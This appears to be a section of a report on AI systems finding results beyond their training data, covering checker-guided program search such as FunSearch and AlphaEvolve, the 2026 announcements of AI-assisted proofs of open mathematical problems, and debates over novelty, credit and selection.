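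None of these agent tests included people working under the same limits. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had worked, so it compared each model's attempt with a human success. If 50 groups had tried to improve the same kind of training and only one had found SDPO, a typical group would have failed the test too. A fair control would give experienced researchers who had never heard of SDPO the same starting code, the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet, and grade their methods the same way. Such researchers become harder to find as the method spreads.

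Newer models create a similar problem. Once a discovery enters their training data, testers need a more recent one, which may be easier or harder to reinvent. If a newer model then scores higher, testers can't tell whether the model is better or the task is easier unless they also run the older model on the new task.

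## Search with an automatic checker

A model can reach a solution that it would almost never write in one attempt if software checks its partial results and builds on the good ones. The model's parameters stay fixed during this search. Only the prompt changes, and the earlier results it comes to include make different continuations probable. Developers can also train the model on what the search finds, but the systems described here don't need that.

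The number of attempts saved by checking each step, shown earlier for a three-step proof, grows quickly with the number of steps. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, it gets all ten right in one of every 10²⁰ attempts on average. At a million attempts per second, that would take about three million years. If a checker confirms each correct step before the model moves on to the next, the whole solution takes about 1,000 tries at single steps on average.

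The number of tries saved depends on how many steps the search must get right before the checker can confirm progress. If the checker could confirm steps only in groups of two, the search would need about 50,000 tries, and if only in groups of five, about 20 billion. The calculation also assumes that every confirmed step leads towards a solution. In practice a candidate can score well and still be a dead end, so most search systems keep many different candidates.

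### FunSearch

Programmers have long used evolutionary search to write code, a method called genetic programming. The software makes random changes to programs and keeps the better ones, but people have to decide which kinds of change to allow. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) replaced the random changes with edits from a language model trained on programmers' edits.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this idea to improve on known results in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set for each n, and mathematicians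 know its exact size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there are about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to search.

The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set by repeatedly adding the string with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. The model only had to write the function that assigns the priorities. One round of the search works like this:

1. A program store holds the functions found so far, divided into separate groups called islands.
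2. The software picks an island and takes two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in the prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, and adds the heading of an empty version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. The checker runs the new function and scores it by the size of the resulting cap set. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
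5. The remaining functions go back to the same island. Every four hours, the software clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving one.

For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. Each of FunSearch's results took around a million samples.

Searching for programs instead of sets helped because a structured object often has a short description. In a related problem, FunSearch found a set of 237,984 strings, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. FunSearch also needs a score that measures degrees of improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that proving theorems was outside its scope because it was unclear how to score a partial proof.

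### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The new system can edit whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. The software takes a parent program from the store, along with other programs that may supply ideas, and puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the user provides. The model replies with edits, each giving the lines to replace and the new lines. The software applies the edits, runs the new program and stores it with its score. To save time, it can run easy tests first and drop programs that fail them.

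AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The standard method needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Some earlier methods also need fewer than 49, but they don't extend to larger matrices of ordinary numbers, as AlphaEvolve's does. For two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, applying AlphaEvolve's method recursively at five levels takes 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

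The 48-step method came from a standard search program that the model had improved over 15 successive rounds of edits, rather than from the model directly. The program searches for such methods by gradually adjusting numbers. Some edits added random noise to help it explore, and another pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. Such techniques are familiar in machine learning, so this looks like composition that led to a new mathematical result.

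Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. The critic Ernest Davis counts successes on 13 mathematical problems for AlphaEvolve and four for FunSearch.

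In a larger test of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The rediscoveries could partly reflect memory. In one case, AlphaEvolve's construction was almost the same as one in a paper that the researchers had not supplied, but that the underlying model may have seen in training. The improvements are better evidence that it can find new solutions, because the model can't have copied them from the literature.

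Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that mathematicians could have found with standard ideas if someone had spent the time to find the right combination. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. AlphaEvolve finds examples but does not prove general statements, so it can show that 593 spheres fit but not that 594 don't.

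Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that used openly available models to match or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. In November 2026, DeepMind described a newer approach that combines teams of agents with formal verification. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, use it to improve quantum algorithms for modelling chemistry, enzymes and fusion energy.

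### Searching over plans

Simple repeated sampling often wastes attempts because a model tends to write the same program again with small changes. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation*, suggest that training after pretraining is partly responsible, since it usually favours one correct answer over a variety. Raising the temperature often changes details of the code but not the underlying idea.

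To test how much the idea matters, researchers had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs for each idea. For most ideas, either nearly all the programs worked or nearly none did. So if the idea is wrong, generating more programs from it helps little.

In Wang and colleagues' method, PlanSearch, the model generates varied ideas before it writes any code. It first makes three to six observations about the problem, such as "use binary search". The software forms every subset of at most two observations, which gives 16 subsets if there are five observations. The model derives further observations from each subset, and the software combines these in the same way. The model turns each combination into a plan in words, then criticises that plan as if it were wrong and writes another. It translates every plan into pseudocode and then into Python,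 which usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations are false, but this does little harm because the tests reject programs that don't work.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Wang and colleagues used only problems from May to September 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended.

| Model | One sample | 200 samples | 200 samples with PlanSearch |
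|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but Wang and colleagues report similar findings when the methods had the same, sufficiently large amount of computation. For several models, PlanSearch made a single answer less likely to be correct because it spread its attempts over more ideas. It therefore depends on a checker to pick out the programs that work.

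Wang and colleagues also measured variety directly. They had another model judge whether pairs of programs used similar ideas, and defined the diversity score as the share of pairs judged dissimilar. Methods and models with higher scores improved more when the number of samples increased from one to 200.

PlanSearch raised o1-mini's score by only half a point. That model already writes a long chain of thought before answering, as do the leading models of late 2026, so PlanSearch may add little to their scores too.

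### Is it just random search?

Goedecke objects that a language model combined with a checker is too much like random search. A random number generator combined with a program that tests for primes will find new primes, but nobody would credit the generator with inventing them.

That pair succeeds because primes are common. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is prime. That is about one in 230 for random 100-digit numbers, so even a perfect generator would save only a couple of hundred tries per prime. Useful programs are far rarer among random strings. As calculated earlier, picking tokens at random would produce a given 1,000-token text with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and no realistic number of programs that also work would make up for that.

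Genetic programming is a fairer comparison because it starts from programs that already run. The baseline in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) is a standard version, which replaces a random part of a program with randomly generated code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model makes more effective changes because it has learned common patterns from human code. A direct test would count the random changes needed to reach the same cap set or matrix method. AlphaEvolve's published ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system, compare different language models instead.

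A better model can need fewer proposals to find a solution, which suggests that the model supplies more than random variation. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, using the same problem and checker. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. Novikov and colleagues also got worse results on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model. But FunSearch's results depended little on the choice of model, as long as the model had trained on enough code. Georgiev and colleagues also found that adding a weaker model sometimes helped, perhaps because it brought more variety.

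They also estimate that searching over programs can require thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than changing a mathematical object one small piece at a time. This doesn't always reduce the total computation, since a model call takes far more computation than a small change to a graph. AlphaEvolve therefore often has the model write a search program, which can test millions of candidates without further model calls. Part of the result then comes from a fast, fairly blind search that the model designed.

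Keeping and improving earlier programs helps more on some problems than others. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both matrix multiplication and sphere packing. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that two much simpler methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. One samples independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, without favouring high scores. Where independent sampling does as well as an evolutionary system, the model could already produce a good solution in a practical number of attempts, so selection contributes little.

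*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted from an earlier version of the same program.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of some mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimisation method with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the full run's best score. Goedecke's objection therefore has some force for the later part of these runs, where the model was often doing work that an ordinary tuning program could do. It has less force for the structure of the programs being tuned, which the model had helped to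 develop.

### Who deserves the credit

The model proposes solutions. In the matrix example, it chose which techniques to combine and turned them into working code. The checker rejects mistakes, and its scores determine which proposals the search builds on. Without it, the 512-string cap set would have gone unrecognised among a million outputs. A loophole in the checker can also steer the search towards worthless solutions.

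People choose the problem, write the checker and decide how to score partial success. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders and got better results than they expected from counting how many touched. Moving two cylinders closer together changes the distance score even if they don't yet touch and the count stays the same.

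Hints from people can also have a large effect. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a small Nikodym set, a collection of points in a finite grid of q² points that satisfies a condition about lines. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, but not how. It quickly found sets that left out roughly that many and eventually matched the best known result. Someone working on an open problem usually can't give this hint, because nobody knows what is possible.

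People also contributed during FunSearch's search. Its first discovery about how fast cap sets grow with n raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, noticed a symmetry in how it treated the digits, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the total gain came after people had interpreted the model's code.

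The amount of human work varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Many of the mathematical problems already had a clear quantity to maximise, which may explain much of the difference.

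A result from August 2026 allows a rough division of credit between people and AlphaEvolve. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. People first reformulated the optimisation problem, which let them adjust 7 million numbers instead of about 25,000, and wrote a new program to solve it. This lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved the program, bringing the total reduction to about 0.000162. People's changes account for about 60% of the gain and AlphaEvolve's for about 40%, though AlphaEvolve was building on their work.

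By October, OpenAI had lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, a further reduction about 750 times as large. Every improvement in the previous 40 years, including the one in August, had refined the laser method. As *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains, OpenAI's proof started instead from identities for multiplying polynomials.

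## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

The new bound on matrix multiplication is one of several hundred results on open problems that AI systems produced in 2026. Nobody had found these solutions before, so they are outside the training data at least word for word. We have to judge case by case whether they are outside it in other senses. The results are case reports rather than experiments, and developers chose the problems and announced the successes, so a case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens or what made it possible.

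### From May to November

On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every positive δ. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed positive δ.

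In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that a function built from polynomials has an inverse built from polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning.

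OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems in early August. The company said that none of them had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, and that it had spent less than $2,000 on each (Willison, 2026). Later that month, Alpöge announced that the six-sphere, a six-dimensional version of the surface of a ball, has a complex structure, which means that complex numbers can be used consistently as coordinates on it. Quanta Magazine reports that Claude helped write the paper, which is nearly 100 pages long.

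In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 problems at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on 20 November. On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

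A few days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, within hours of each other, proofs that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that both proofs concern the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of any size can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that the arithmetic needed for permanents grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. Because both companies' models reached this result, it is unlikely to be a lucky sample from one of them.

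### The October release

OpenAI's October release is the most useful for judging success rates because the company also disclosed how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarises the figures as they stood four days later. The numbers marked "about" come from the paper's percentages.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
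| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| With a complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% of the 372 |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

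OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. If each failure used as much computation as a success, the total is about 32 hours for every published result. OpenAI also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues conclude that OpenAI didn't use the swarms of 10,000 agents here that it had used before.

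If each problem got one attempt, the model's average chance of producing a publishable result was about 9%. It can't have been one in a million, or 4,000 attempts would almost certainly have produced nothing. But each attempt lasted for hours and could include many failed approaches, and the same proof might have been extremely improbable as an immediate answer to the prompt. Most likely, the model produced some of these proofs fairly often when given time to reason, even though the training distribution would almost never produce them.

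### Counterexamples and general proofs

In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved were solved by finding counterexamples, although models could also prove difficult statements. His examples were the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and two of OpenAI's ten August problems.

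One of those two concerns groups, the algebraic objects that describe symmetry. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it, and OpenAI's model constructed the first group that isn't sofic. The other concerns Ramsey numbers. Suppose we draw a line between every pair of points in a set and give each line one of k colours. With enough points, some three must form a triangle of a single colour. The minimum is six points for two colours and 17 for three. The model showed that this minimum grows faster than any exponential function of k.

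A counterexample can require a hard proof as well as a search. To show that a group isn't sofic, for example, one has to prove that no sequence of approximations works. So even if models could find only counterexamples, the kind of search that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve carried out might not be enough to explain their success.

Gowers also found it surprisingly hard to say what a counterexample is. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some point N is the sum of three primes. The opposite statement is that, however large N is, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Formally, Vinogradov found an N that is a counterexample to the opposite statement. Nobody describes his theorem that way, because the hard part was proving the result for all the odd numbers above N, not finding N.

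By October, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the results. Gowers was talking about the most famous problems, while Leech and colleagues counted all 372, so the comparison isn't exact. But the biggest results of the autumn were also general proofs, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Gowers had expected his remarks to date quickly, and this one was out of date after about two months.

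### Known techniques in distant problems

The clearest case of composition involves the work of the mathematician Roman Sauer. One of his favourite techniques is to replace a manifold, a curved space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' comments, Sauer says that the technique and both papers appear in the solutions to problems 207 and 335 in OpenAI's release. He calls these solutions "deeply creative" and says the two problems could hardly be further apart.

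The main technique here had already been published, but the idea of using it on these problems was new. The work therefore combines existing ideas in a new way rather than introducing a new concept. Sauer describes his own research similarly. He repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again, and says this technique has surprised him several times by working in unexpected places.

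OpenAI's best-known October result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is harder to classify. The Riemann zeta function is defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and its extension to other complex numbers s. Its zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that these real parts are all 1/2. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1. Earlier results had excluded only regions at the strip's edges that narrow towards zero width as the imaginary part of s grows.

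There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the new result limits the error in the predicted count to about 10³⁵, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10²⁰.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying that a person who had produced this proof would receive "an instant Fields Medal". Leech and colleagues quote a much less enthusiastic verdict on its originality, "nothing much", though they add a question mark. The paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. It also proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined that one could prove such a strong partial result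 without proving the whole Riemann hypothesis. An important result can therefore come from a modest-looking combination of existing methods, and experts missed this one for so long, which suggests that it was hard to find. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average probably doesn't apply to it.

Another proof relied partly on results that had not been published before. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the result to fractions by defining the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find such a formula. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof does not need this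 definition and relies on two other new theorems from the same release. A model that proves its own lemmas and builds on them can reach a theorem that no single combination of published results would give. Each lemma may still be a combination of known parts, in which case the theorem is built from known parts in several steps.

### The Unique Games proof

The strongest claim that a model invented something new concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of variables, where choosing a value for one variable in a pair leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. Khot conjectured that if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the conditions can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer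 can check quickly. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard method does.

Proofs of this type usually rely on a code, a way of writing a possible solution as a long string with so much repetition that reading a few symbols reveals many kinds of mistake. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, on the night of the release. He quotes her as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction, and that it is neither the long code nor the short code, the two that specialists would expect.

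Whether this counts as a missing concept depends on what we take as the parts, as with the definition of a group. Codes, noise tests and recursion were all familiar, and we can presumably define the new code in terms of them. But if the parts are specific codes, the proof needed one that the literature lacked. Moshkovitz thought a proof using a more natural code might exist, so the problem may not have required the new one. She is a specialist, but she was commenting after one evening with a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help.

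Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) reports that three computer scientists working in the same area hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

Barrier results could test novelty more objectively than experts' impressions do. These are theorems showing that a particular technique cannot solve a particular problem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives the example of relativising techniques, which cannot settle whether P equals NP. If barriers excluded every known technique for some problem, any solution would have to contain a new one. But barriers cover specific techniques, and mathematicians can often get round them by combining two. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper cites earlier work without explaining how that work can apply despite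 known impossibility results. Explaining this clearly would also show what is new in the proof.

Much human mathematics combines known ideas or is badly explained. Gasarch makes this point ironically when he says that AI is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly, while mathematicians have new ideas and explain them well.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

An unreleased version of Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an employee asked the model in August to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. This was Claude's first known attempt, and it didn't produce a proof.

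Alpöge's involvement was much closer in the autumn. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and most of what is public about the division of labour comes from him. The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found for a related problem, in which one counts the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method builds a function of degree d that is zero at each of the N solutions, and not just once but at least m times over. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so

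N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

For example, if d is 1,000 and m is 20, there are at most 50 solutions. A larger m gives a tighter limit. Showing that a zero is repeated involves taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. This is one reason Stepanov's argument did not carry over to the original problem.

In Alpöge's simplified case, two quite different ideas worked together, one of them new. He led Claude to the corresponding setting in the full problem, and Claude then did most of the technical work. The ideas from the simplified case led them to try a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link plays a role similar to that of a repeated zero. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected other mathematicians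 to find this astonishing. He says he doesn't have a good command of some of the mathematics involved, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Stepanov's method and theta lifts were already published, so most of what outsiders can so far follow of the proof looks like a composition of known methods, on a scale that nobody had tried. The proof was also a joint effort. The August attempt and the November proof differ in the amount of human guidance and probably in the model, so we can't tell from them whether Claude could have found the proof alone. We also can't tell whether Alpöge could have found it without Claude, although he had thought of it as a problem for later decades of his career.

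He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in that language. He decided not to release a prose version, which was more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared math library. Several independently written programs then checked every step.

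### A map of five proofs

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof draws on different parts of mathematics. He sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file of a Lean proof to one of those fields based on the names of the file and the results in it. He compared five proofs, two found by AI systems (the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem) and three found by people (Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture).

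Zador measured each proof's effective number of fields, which equals N if the proof's steps are spread evenly over N fields and is lower if they are spread unevenly. Zador also measured the share of links that join different fields, where a link means that one step uses another. The Riemann proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29%.

This fits what mathematicians have said about AI proofs and the idea that a model trained on every field can make connections that a specialist would miss, but it is weak evidence for either. Zador points out that he isn't a mathematician, that software produced the whole map, and that the sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Five proofs are also a very small sample, and there is no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with. Any proof of it might need that many fields, whether a person or an AI wrote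 it.

The length of the code could also affect the scores. Alpöge's library relies directly only on Mathlib, so any other background it needs has to be built from scratch and counts as part of the proof. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic have since used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Running Zador's analysis on that version would show how much of the breadth comes from the argument and how much from the way Claude first wrote it.

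Finding the proof depended on Claude's training and Alpöge's guidance, which made the right steps probable. Zador compares the search to Deep Blue's chess, because every theorem follows from the axioms and a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The comparison conveys how many possible arguments there are, but it is misleading about the method. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and nobody could find a proof this long by trying steps that way.

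### Proofs without understanding

Some critics deny that such a result is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand a proof, share it, and gain understanding from it. Readers can in principle check the reasoning in an ordinary proof themselves, but with 17 million lines of Lean they have to trust the software. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

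This is a serious objection to treating the problem as finished. It matters less for whether a model can find solutions outside its training data, since the theorem is correct and was not in the data, whether or not anyone understands it. It does affect stronger senses of the question, such as whether the proof contains a new concept. Nobody can tell that until someone has read the proof closely enough to separate the concepts from the routine steps.

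The lack of understanding may also be temporary. Within days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed AI systems to write a 265-page explanation and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps that still have to be taken on trust. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to other number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. A method that others can extend so quickly isn't sterile, even if AI again did most of the work. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

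In a summer lecture, Terence Tao had argued that mathematicians should value this kind of work more and being first less. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". New concepts have often entered mathematics at that stage, when someone asked why a long calculation worked. If the same happens here, it will be hard to tell whether the concept was already in the model's proof or came from the people and systems that simplified it.

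### What sceptics expected

In 2025, the researchers Abram Demski and Cole Wyeth took language models' lack of novel insights as evidence that the models were missing something important. Wyeth added that their few mathematical discoveries so far were mostly better bounds, found by trying many combinations. That was a fair description of much of the work with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, but it doesn't fit the Unique Games or Riemann proofs.

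Wyeth had become less confident by late 2025, though he still saw no very convincing original insight from language models. In early 2026 he conceded a bet after Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on a benchmark than he had expected, and said he now thought very short timelines for advanced AI were more likely than not. The bet was about a benchmark score, so it didn't test his claim about insight. The mathematical results of the following months were a much more direct test.

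Specialists underestimated the pace as well. In January, Gasarch expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years to resolve. *Scientific American*'s "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem" stated in August that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October, five weeks before the hypothesis was proved, that solving it would take something beyond current AI. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

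In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. The solution may turn out to be such a connection. If so, Tao predicted the kind of solution correctly but was wrong to think that the models of 2026 could not help to find it.

These solutions remove an argument that sceptics used for years, that if models could go beyond their data, they would have solved something important by now. They don't prove that models can invent concepts. A sceptic can still say that every solution so far is a recombination, but must then accept that recombination can produce results that leading experts thought were decades away.

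### Selection, training and unread proofs

A developer that tries many problems and announces only the ones it solves will look impressive even if its model usually fails. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions in August, a success rate of 2%. The October rate was 9%, and Leech and colleagues mention an earlier announcement with a rate of 45%. These rates depend so heavily on the choice of problems that we can't use them to tell whether the models improved. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in October that OpenAI had not explained how it selected its problems.

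This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. Still, one proof is little evidence about the 94% of problems on OpenAI's list that its model did not fully solve.

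Most of the October proofs are also too recent and too badly written for anyone to judge their originality with confidence. Gasarch found that even experts had trouble reading them. He mentions an argument by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen that a Lean version does not match the written proof it accompanies. If so, a reader of the paper may be judging the originality of a different argument from the one the computer checked.

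Little has been published about how the models worked. Only ten of OpenAI's October results come with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries reasoning traces because they compress the attempts. Readers can't tell from the summaries how many failed approaches the model explored or where a decisive idea first appeared.

The developers have disclosed even less about training. Both companies used unreleased models for much of this work. A model may have been trained on its own proofs of thousands of related problems, checked by Lean, as DeepMind's AlphaProof was. Its training data would then include proofs that no person had written, so a step that looks original compared with the human literature might be routine in the model's own earlier proofs.

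## Training a model on the solutions it has found itself

Training a model on its own checked proofs is one case of a general proposal to let a model search for solutions, add those that a checker accepts to its training data, and search again with the improved model. Search alone doesn't change the model's parameters, so what it finds on one problem doesn't help with the next. Retraining adds solutions to the training distribution that the original distribution would almost never produce.

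### The loop

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used a simple version:

1. Choose problems whose answers a checker can judge.
2. Sample several answers to each problem from the current model.
3. Keep the answers that the checker accepts.
4. Fine-tune the base model on them.
5. Go back to step 2 with the fine-tuned model.

Training in step 4 started from the base model every time. Training the previous round's model further instead gave similar scores on the task itself but much worse scores on other tasks.

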